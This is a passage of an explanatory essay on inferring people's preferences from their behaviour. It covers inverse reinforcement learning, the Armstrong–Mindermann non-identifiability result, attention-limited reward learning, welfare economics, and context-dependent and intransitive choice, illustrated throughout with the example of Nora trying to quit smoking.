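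In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI version, the observer infers a reward function, which scores what a person does in each situation. The value of an action is its own reward plus the rewards the person can expect later, with distant rewards counting for less. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers care about, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

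The method is less suited to Nora. If she buys a packet on nine mornings out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so the packet scores ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than no packet. In this model, the better option always has more than an even chance, so whatever someone does most of the time counts as her preference. If Nora's purchases are lapses, more data will make the observer almost certain of something false, because the standard error of the estimated difference falls from about 1 after ten mornings to about 0.1 after a thousand.

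### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming any particular kind of error. They model the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which makes the observer's task as easy as possible.

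Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose that Nora always buys a packet at the kiosk, where she craves one, and always buys patches at the chemist's, where she doesn't. All of these pairs predict exactly that:

| What Nora wants | How she plans |
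|---|---|
| To quit | Well, except when she has a craving |
| Nothing | She does the same things whatever she wants |
| A packet at the kiosk, patches at the chemist's | Perfectly |
| Anything but a packet at the kiosk, anything but patches at the chemist's | She always does what she wants least |
| To keep smoking | Badly, except when she has a craving |

The first pair is the one Nora's sister would recognise. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate. In the second, every action has a reward of 0. In the third, whatever Nora does has a reward of 1 and anything else has 0, so she maximises reward perfectly. The fourth changes the sign of that reward function and makes her a perfect minimiser. The last pair changes the sign of the first pair's reward function, and its planner turns any reward function into the behaviour that the first planner would produce from the opposite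 one.

Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which actions are best, and an observer can remove some ambiguities by watching a person in more environments. Watching Nora more can't help here, because all five pairs predict the same behaviour from her in every situation.

The pairs imply different ways to help her. An assistant that accepted the third pair would fetch her cigarettes whenever she passed a kiosk, and one that accepted the fourth would stop her from buying patches. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

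### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an object. They argue that it doesn't favour the intended pair:

1. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour generates it, once the planner acts on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour.
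2. A few lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs. So these pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour, and they are among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward function also takes little code. So the intended pair and its reverse are about equally simple.
4. The intended pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains a detailed account of the person's errors.

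They support the last step by pointing out that knowing a bias exists is not enough, because the intended pair would have to include the size of its effects for each person. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would also depend on who was judging, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's judgement of what is rational can change after they hear an argument.

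The argument is only partly formal. The first three steps hold for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stood for the intended pair, and no agreed definition excludes such languages. The last step is a conjecture because "intended" means "compatible with human judgements about rationality", and nobody can state those judgements exactly. Being able to do so would probably solve the problem.

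Two pairs that are "about equally simple" can still differ greatly in probability. The theorem limits the difference in length between a pair and its reverse, but doesn't make it zero. An observer who halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program would favour a pair that was 20 bits shorter by a million to one. Those 20 bits would come from the design of the programming language, not from anything Nora did, so it would be luck if they favoured the right pair.

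Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude them, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect similar pairs to take their place, such as one in which Nora sometimes wants nothing and otherwise wants to do exactly what she does.

They compare the result to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison fits half of the problem well. Calling Nora's purchase at the kiosk a lapse implies that she fell short of a standard, which isn't part of her behaviour. But what Nora wants may also be a fact about her mind, in which case part of the gap is between facts about her behaviour and facts about her mind.

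An example from their appendix supports this second reading. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her hand beats any he could hold except a pair of tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he does have them. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice, and anyone who could read the program would know which version was playing. The theorem therefore concerns what can be inferred from behaviour, and leaves open what examining the brain might add. But the reader of the program has to know that a certain variable stands for the chance of winning, and variables in a brain aren't labelled.

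### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree when they judge one another's lapses. The theorem applies to people as well as computers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions. These are beliefs, not learned from observing behaviour, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions for machines.

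Near-rationality is the easiest assumption to use. It rules out the explanations that Nora ignores her goals or always does what she wants least. It doesn't rule out the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, because that makes her planning perfect. Researchers therefore also have to restrict the reward function. They might let it depend only on a person's situation, not on their actions.

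An observer also cannot test whether a person is nearly rational by checking whether that assumption fits their behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour that gives every action some chance is what a noisily rational person would do under some reward function. That function need not be the person's own. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that very small errors in the assumed link between rewards and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. Assuming some noise is still safer than assuming none. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds of departure from its assumptions, while a model of perfect choice tolerates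 none.

A more ambitious approach is to write known biases into the planner. An observer who expects people to overvalue the near future can try to infer Nora's impatience and her goals together. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this could help. They simulated people, because using real ones would have required already knowing their true reward functions. They gave the simulated people eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and calculated what an ideal observer would learn from their behaviour.

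An observer who wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational could infer the person's preferences less accurately than one who ignored the behaviour and kept an initial guess. In one simulation, a short-sighted walker took a nearby reward because it did not look far enough ahead to find a distant one. The observer concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

Observers who knew a person's bias could learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible reward functions. When it planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two cars in much the same way whatever its reward function, so the observer learned almost nothing. When it planned only three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, and its behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the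 reward function. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who treated the person's errors as random noise.

These results are a good reason to model biases, but the simulated people each had one bias, and the best results required the observer to know it exactly. Real people have many biases, some of which may not have been identified. A machine could try to learn the biases along with the goals, as Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019, but the benefit was very limited, according to Chan and colleagues. The method also needs assumptions, such as that people are close to noisily rational or that their goals are already known for some tasks.

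In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This one assumption accounts for many biases. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions that someone has thought about for longer, which seems right in most cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may avoid the degenerate pairs problem.

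Assuming that people make good use of limited mental resources makes two of these explanations unlikely, since carefully working against one's own aims saves no effort, and a planner that ignores its goals makes no use of its resources. But if Nora wants exactly what she does, she hardly needs to think at all, so ruling out that explanation also requires limits on what people might want. The assumption also suits some errors better than others. A miscalculated tip comes from too little thought, but a craving may not, and another ten minutes at the kiosk might make it worse.

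The remaining option is to ask people which actions are mistakes. A machine could treat the answers from Nora, her sister and others as evidence about her planner. This approach comes closest to what we mean by a mistake. But such judgements vary between cultures and over time, and people overlook their own biases more than other people's, so the preferences inferred for Nora would partly depend on who did the judging.

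### When raters do not look closely

A small version of the same problem affects companies that train AI systems on people's comparisons of two answers. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons, so if raters choose the two answers about equally often, the answers get nearly equal scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can have two causes. The answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters rarely notice, such as avoiding a subtle error. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds is

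η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better the first answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the rater pays to this particular pair, and η is a default, such as a tendency to pick the longer answer.

Suppose raters choose the first answer 73% of the time, so that the logarithm of the odds is about 1. Any of these explanations gives exactly that result:

- The first answer is better by 1, and raters pay full attention (Δ = 1, β = 1, η = 0).
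- It is better by 10, but raters barely notice (Δ = 10, β = 0.1, η = 0).
- It is worse by 1, but its length adds 2 (Δ = −1, β = 1, η = 2).

Xing proves that this holds for any number of answers. Whatever rewards and levels of attention we assume, some set of defaults reproduces the data, so more comparisons of the same kind can't separate rewards, attention and defaults. If we can rule out defaults, the majority is right about which answer in each pair is better, but we still can't learn anything from the size of its lead.

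Even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair, the fitted scores can rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose A is worth 2, B 1 and C 0, and C's faults are obvious next to B but not next to A. The log odds might then be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. No scores fit all three, because the first and third together require A to lead C by 0.6. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first although most raters preferred A to B. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models, contain more inconsistency of this sort than chance would explain, but pooling votes from different people could also produce it.

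Attention also affects how many comparisons a researcher needs. For small differences, halving β multiplies the number needed to tell which of two answers is better by roughly four or more. Xing therefore suggests recording how long people take. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so the times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices almost entirely lacked. These people were trying to see a difference, but a bored rater who skims two long answers is also quick. Using response times therefore requires assuming that people answer quickly because the comparison is easy rather than because they are careless.

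### Choices that economists set aside

Economists who study welfare face the same problem when someone's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to solve it without making any claim about what the person really wants. They separate the options in a choice from its ancillary conditions, such as the time of day or the order of a list. These conditions may affect the choice, but a planner acting for the person treats them as irrelevant. X is unambiguously chosen over Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. A planner may count a change from Y to X as an improvement only in that case.

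This relation never forms a cycle, and it never ranks anything on a menu above an option the person chooses from that menu. But it often leaves pairs unranked. If Nora buys a packet at the kiosk on Monday and turns one down at home on Sunday, neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other.

To get more verdicts, Bernheim and Rangel set some choices aside. They treat a choice as suspect if the person was wrong about her options because she didn't notice something, forgot it, or wrongly predicted what would follow. A suspect choice is a mistake if it conflicts with choices that are not suspect. For example, an American in Britain looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. We wouldn't conclude that she wanted to be run over, since she chooses differently when she notices the traffic. Evidence that a choice is suspect can also come from outside the person's choices.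 If someone chose one option after hearing a description and another after reading part of it, we would discount the second choice if we learned that the room was dark when she read it.

Their argument about addiction applies to Nora. Drawing on neuroscience, they say that after repeated use of an addictive drug, encountering something associated with it disrupts the brain system that predicts rewards. If a kiosk has this effect on Nora, her purchases there rest on false predictions. Setting those purchases aside leaves the choices she makes at home, which favour quitting.

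That conclusion depends on evidence about her brain. Without it, someone could just as well discard her calm choices, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that we can't tell from choices alone which ones to keep. Letting Nora decide which of her choices should count wouldn't help either. If she decided on a quiet Sunday, her decision would be another calm choice, and she would need a further choice to give it authority over the others.

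Their rule is therefore also a normative assumption, but a modest one. Hardly anyone thinks a planner should respect a choice that someone made without the relevant information, and the rule leaves options unranked when there is too little evidence to rank them.

### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have preferred if she had reasoned without error, a procedure that critics call preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychological flaws keep it from acting on. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce one consistent ranking.

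They imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The cake's position might still affect SuperReasoner, because a cake at the front could catch his eye and make him want it without his miscalculating or forgetting anything. If so, removing Joe's errors doesn't reveal a preference that is independent of the cake's position. Similarly, when people ask more than twice as much to sell a mug as others would give up to get one, we can't tell from the inconsistency which price is the mistake.

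Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. We can rank electricity deals by price without reference to anyone's psychology, but we have no such independent ranking of cake and apples.

Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification, but the objection affects it less because Bernheim and Rangel don't claim that a complete ranking underlies people's choices. If Joe's choice still depends on which item is at the front of the counter after they have set aside the suspect cases, they leave cake and apples unranked. Infante and colleagues call the unpurified version of this rule "rather unhelpful", which is fair if a planner has to put something at the front. They had also criticised Daniel Hausman, who responded as well. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledged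 that he does not fully endorse purification.

Another reply, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purifying preferences only means making them fit together, we don't have to suppose that a perfect reasoner already exists inside the person. An outsider can make the preferences consistent, much as an editor can make a manuscript consistent without believing that a consistent draft already exists.

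This answers the charge of bad psychology, but there is usually more than one way to make inconsistent preferences consistent. Nora's preferences would be consistent if she stopped wanting either the packet at the kiosk or the patches. Choosing between these changes requires a reason to trust one desire over the other, and consistency doesn't provide one.

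## Preferences that depend on context

Joe was likelier to take cream cake when it stood at the front of the counter, although it was the same cake wherever it stood. A ranking gives each option one place, so it can't represent a preference that changes with the circumstances of the choice. Researchers have studied three such circumstances closely:

- The menu: adding an option changes how someone chooses among the others.
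- The description: people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.
- The method of asking: people favour one option when they choose between two, and the other when they put a price on each.

### The last apple and the frog's legs

An imaginary guest described by Amartya Sen and an imaginary diner described by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa have become standard examples of preferences that depend on the menu.

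| Person | Smaller menu | Choice | Larger menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest at a dinner table | nothing, an apple | nothing | nothing, the same apple, another apple | the first apple |
| Diner in a strange restaurant | steak, fish | fish | steak, fish, frog's legs, fried snails | steak |

The guest and the diner both violate Chernoff's condition, also called property α. It requires that if someone chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The guest takes the first apple when there are two, so she should take it when it is the only one. The diner picks steak from four dishes, so he should pick it from two. Both also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

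No single ranking can fit such choices, because the option a ranking puts highest on a menu is also highest on any smaller menu that includes it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) note in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that, conversely, if someone picks exactly one option from every possible menu and never breaks the condition, a single ranking fits all her choices.

Yet neither person seems irrational. The guest thinks it rude to take the last apple. The diner likes a good steak but expects an ordinary kitchen to ruin one, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) points out that the guest's standard refers to the menu itself, since whether an apple is the last one depends on what other fruit is there. The diner cares about the quality of the steak and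 uses the menu only as evidence of it.

The diner's choices fit ordinary expected utility theory if we treat steak as a gamble. Suppose a good steak is worth 1 to him, fish 0.6 and a bad steak 0. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that the steak will be good, steak is worth 0.4 and he orders fish. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises his estimate to 80%, steak is worth 0.8 and he orders steak, even though his preferences among good steak, fish and bad steak are the same.

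Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, doubts that such cases break the condition. In a similar example of Sen's, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Baccelli observes that if she had heard about the cocaine first, she would probably refuse a later invitation to tea alone. Once she has learned everything she can from both menus, she stays at home either way, so her choices satisfy the condition. This reply doesn't work for the guest, who learns nothing about the first apple from seeing a second.

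### Can choices contradict each other?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued from such examples that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other by themselves, but the acts of taking an apple on one occasion and leaving it on another conflict only given some view of what the person was trying to do.

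Baccelli supports Sen's conclusion by imagining a twin for the guest. The twin makes the same choices and has the same beliefs, but doesn't care about manners. Only the twin's choices are puzzling, so the difference must lie in what the two care about.

Many theorists reply that the example misdescribes the guest's options. She has three: taking one of several apples, taking nothing, and taking the last apple. If she ranks them in that order, she is consistent. Baccelli treats another of Sen's examples the same way, in which a person always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when offered only the small and the medium, which breaks Chernoff's condition. If we instead describe each slice by its size rank on the plate, she takes the second-ranked slice both times.

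Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and remove the forbidden ones from the menu. They represent a norm as a list of the options it forbids on each menu, and require a person to choose a permitted option that she considers at least as good as every other permitted option. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, the guest has only one permitted option. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, although he would have left the last pear. He weighs manners against other considerations, which suggests including manners in the description of the options.

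A third response is to allow the person more than one ranking. The diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options, if a different ranking may apply to each menu. When N is large, nearly all possible patterns of choice need that many. They therefore hold that an explanation achieves less the more rankings it uses. Counting rankings can still mislead. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice follows a very simple rule, but explaining her choices from up to eight slices takes three rankings.

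### How finely to describe the options

Redescribing the options can also explain too much, as it could when regret was added to the outcomes of the Allais gambles. If the description includes the whole menu, "curry from a menu of curry and lasagne" and "curry from a menu of curry and soup" are different options, and no option appears on two menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that it is then logically impossible to violate conditions such as Chernoff's, which makes those conditions useless as tests of rationality.

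John Broome raised this problem with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go climbing would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, but it disappears if we treat staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering as different options. He ranks the first above Rome and the second below mountaineering.

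Redescribing the options in this way also works for people who have no such justification for their preferences. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines Herb, who wants only a good return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different options, Herb's preferences are consistent, just as Maurice's are.

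Broome answers that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but require a person to be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, so Maurice may draw his distinction, but Herb may not draw his unless the pairing of the shares affects his return.

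This answer creates a problem for followers of David Hume, who held that no preference is irrational in itself. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) describes moderate Humeans as people who add that some combinations of preferences, such as cyclic ones, are irrational. To apply that restriction, they need to know which outcomes are the same, and on Broome's account this means calling some individual preferences irrational. If they refuse, they can't criticise any pattern of practical preferences.

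The philosopher James Dreier tried to spare them this choice by asking about hypothetical preferences. On his test, Maurice's preferences are consistent if he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering when the cowardice was taken away. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, offers the counterexample of Mauricette, who has the same cycle because going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, but she fails his test because she would rather go mountaineering than stay at home whatever else was on offer. The test could cover more comparisons, but then people would have to consider a great many impossible choices to count as rational. Filipović adds that Herb could easily pass the test.

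Mamou holds that the description of an outcome must include everything that matters to the person before anyone applies the axioms, and that a separate theory should determine what belongs in it. But the pairing of the shares matters to Herb. Filipović concludes that we should stop redescribing outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

Broome's answer seems the best of these for anyone who wants to keep consistency as a test, though it is often hard to apply. Filipović supposes that Maurice would stay home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. It isn't clear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to count this as a different outcome. Broome's answer requires normative assumptions, but this is a smaller problem for someone trying to learn a person's values than for a Humean, because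 separating preferences from errors already required such assumptions.

### Decoys

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto tested a kind of dependence on the menu that is harder to justify. Suppose a shop sells a laptop with a six-hour battery for £400 and one with a ten-hour battery for £600, then adds a third with a nine-hour battery for £650. The third laptop is a decoy. It is worse than the £600 laptop on both price and battery life, but its battery lasts longer than the £400 laptop's, so only the £600 laptop looks like a bargain beside it.

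Huber and colleagues gave about 150 business students choices of this form among cars, restaurants, beers and other products, each described by two attributes. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but adding it raised the share of the option it resembled by roughly nine percentage points on average. A person who switches from the £400 laptop to the £600 one when the decoy appears breaks Chernoff's condition, just as the diner does. The effect is also inconsistent with the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, in which adding an option lowers the probability of choosing each of the others.

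The effect is much less dependable outside such experiments. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it usually disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or saw photographs of hotel rooms instead of quality ratings. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that year that only 11 of their 91 attempts reliably produced the effect. Huber and colleagues replied that nobody should expect the effect when people already have strong preferences or don't notice that the decoy is worse. That is a reasonable defence of the original finding, but it means that decoys probably distort few choices between things people know well.

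### Saving 200 or losing 400

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between the first two programmes below, and another between the last two.

| Description of the programme | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| a one-third chance that 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be | 28% |
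| 400 people will die | 22% |
| a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups apparently faced the same choice. Most people who read about lives saved avoided the gamble, while most who read about deaths took it. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at a little over half its original size.

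The psychologist David Mandel offered a more charitable explanation. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. Read that way, the first programme is better than the third. In Mandel's experiments, the effect disappeared when the descriptions included "exactly". But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin later found that the effect remained when they removed the ambiguity, so the ambiguity probably explains only some people's answers.

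### Choosing and pricing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic changed the question and left the options alone. Their experiments, published in 1971, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

On average the bets pay almost the same, about $3.86 and $3.85. Participants chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, playing with their own money, showed the same pattern.

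The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They designed experiments to exclude other possible explanations, including that participants had no reason to think carefully or distrusted psychologists. In one condition, participants played a bet for real money, and the prices they named determined whether they sold it. Reversals became more common. When participants had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% when no money was at stake. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 13% of the time, an asymmetry that random carelessness would not produce.

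Pricing seems to draw attention to the prizes. Someone who has to answer in dollars may start from the $16 and not reduce it enough for the small chance of winning. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found support for this explanation in 1990. Most of the reversals in their study happened because people overpriced the long shot, and only about a tenth came from cyclic preferences.

### Constructed or discovered?

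Slovic took the reversals to support the view that people often construct their preferences when somebody asks, using a method that depends on the question. On this view, the person had no ranking of the bets beforehand, so neither the choice nor the price is a faulty measurement of one.

The best-known evidence for this view is an experiment with social security numbers that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although an arbitrary number influenced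 the amounts, almost all the students offered more for the rare wine than for the ordinary one.

Later studies found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had very little influence on what people would pay for common goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people were paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and got a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides still found a moderate effect overall. Arbitrary numbers therefore influence people's valuations more than standard theory allows, but differences as large as the one between $16 and $56 are not typical.

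Plott, whose own experiments had confirmed the reversals, argued instead in 1996 that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. In his account, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but with practice, feedback and real incentives their choices stabilize and come to reflect what they want. Experiments by James Cox and Grether fit this proposal. When people priced bets in a market over several rounds, their prices came to agree with their choices.

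However, a valuation that settles with experience may not be a preference the person has discovered. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people in repeated markets moved their bids towards the price in earlier rounds, even when that price had no bearing on what the good was worth to them. If the market price acts as another anchor, people in two markets could settle on different stable valuations. A better test of Plott's view is whether people who start from different anchors reach the same valuation. In the noise experiments of Ariely and colleagues, they did not, even after hearing the noises repeatedly.

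Each view probably fits some preferences. Someone who has eaten in the same canteen for years has had many chances to find out whether she likes curry. But people choose a career or decide to give up smoking only a few times, and they rarely get to compare the results.

### Reasons and errors

Dreier suggested asking whether Maurice cares how staying at home relates to the alternative, or simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular. The same question helps with other kinds of dependence on context. The guest would pass this test easily, because she knows that her choice depends on the number of apples and would defend it. Someone who bought the £600 laptop would be unlikely to defend her choice by pointing to a worse laptop on the next shelf, unless she knew nothing about laptops and, like the diner, was using the options on offer to learn something, in this case what a good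 battery usually costs.

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) distinguishes two ways in which context can affect a choice. It can change which features of the options motivate the person, as in framing effects, or the features that motivate her can themselves involve the context, such as whether an act follows a local norm. We can't assume that the first kind of effect is an error and the second reflects a good reason. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet changes what motivates Nora, and she might be grateful for it, while Herb cares about a feature that involves the context but has no good reason to.

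People can also realise on reflection that they have made an error without knowing how to correct it. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who saw both versions of the disease problem were typically puzzled by their own answers. They still wanted to avoid the gamble when they read about lives saved and to take it when they read about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent. They agreed that they had gone wrong but had no view about which answer to give up.

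An observer should therefore treat these cases differently. If Nora leaves the last portion of curry because Ivo is behind her in the queue, the observer should add Ivo to the description of her options, and can then still believe that she likes curry best. If her answer depends on whether the question says "saved" or "die", adding the wording to the description of her options would hide a mistake that she acknowledges. Until she has a reason to prefer one answer, the observer has no basis for ranking the two programmes for her.

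## Non-transitive preferences

Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and the mountains formed a cycle, which disappeared once we described his options more fully. Other failures of transitivity remain under any sensible description of the options. Someone may be indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, but prefer X to Z. Or she may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle of strict preference. A utility function can represent intransitive indifference with a small amendment, but no utility function can represent a cycle of strict preference.

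### Differences too small to taste

Nora is offered 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, the next has one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. She likes her coffee unsweetened but can't taste the difference one grain makes, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she much prefers the first.

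Duncan Luce used an example like this in 1956 to introduce semiorders. A semiorder gives each option a utility u and adds a threshold δ, so that Nora prefers X to Y exactly when

u(X) − u(Y) > δ.

Suppose each grain lowers a cup's utility by 1, and she prefers one cup to another only when its utility is more than 50 higher. Then she is indifferent between 0 and 50 grains, and between 50 and 100, but she prefers 0 to 100. Her strict preferences are still transitive, because if X's utility exceeds Y's by more than 50, and Y's exceeds Z's by more than 50, then X's exceeds Z's by more than 100.

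The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the exact conditions. A complete ranking of finitely many options has a representation of this kind if and only if, for any options W, X, Y and Z:

- If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then W is worse than X or better than Z. (X leads Z by more than two thresholds, so W can't be within one threshold of both.)
- If X is better than Y and Z is better than W, then X is better than W or Z is better than Y. (The two leads add up to more than two thresholds. X's lead over W and Z's lead over Y have the same sum, so one of them must exceed the threshold.)

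If the threshold can vary from pair to pair, the only condition left is that strict preference contains no cycle.

### How cycles arise

The philosopher George Schumm described someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls seem equally good. Likewise, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one.

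Unnoticed differences could produce this cycle. Suppose the balls have the scores below, and she notices a difference of 1 but not 0.5.

| Box | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In each comparison, she notices the one large difference and misses the two small ones that cancel it out. Because the totals are equal, the boxes seem equally good and her cycle seems to be a mistake. But she could reply that all that matters is how the balls look to her, and that a difference she can't see doesn't change that.

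A cycle can also arise when someone notices a difference but thinks it unimportant. In an example from 1955, an academic can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart and the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. He therefore prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

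### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's self-torturer has a device in his body with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can leave it alone or turn it up by one, which pays $10,000 and makes a negligible difference to his pain. He can never turn it down. At the highest settings he would gladly give back his fortune to return to 0. These claims conflict:

1. At every setting, one more step with its $10,000 is better, to him, than staying put.
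2. Setting 0 with no money is better, to him, than setting 1,000 with $10 million.
3. His preferences are transitive.

The first and third imply that setting 1,000 with the money is better than setting 0 without it, which contradicts the second.

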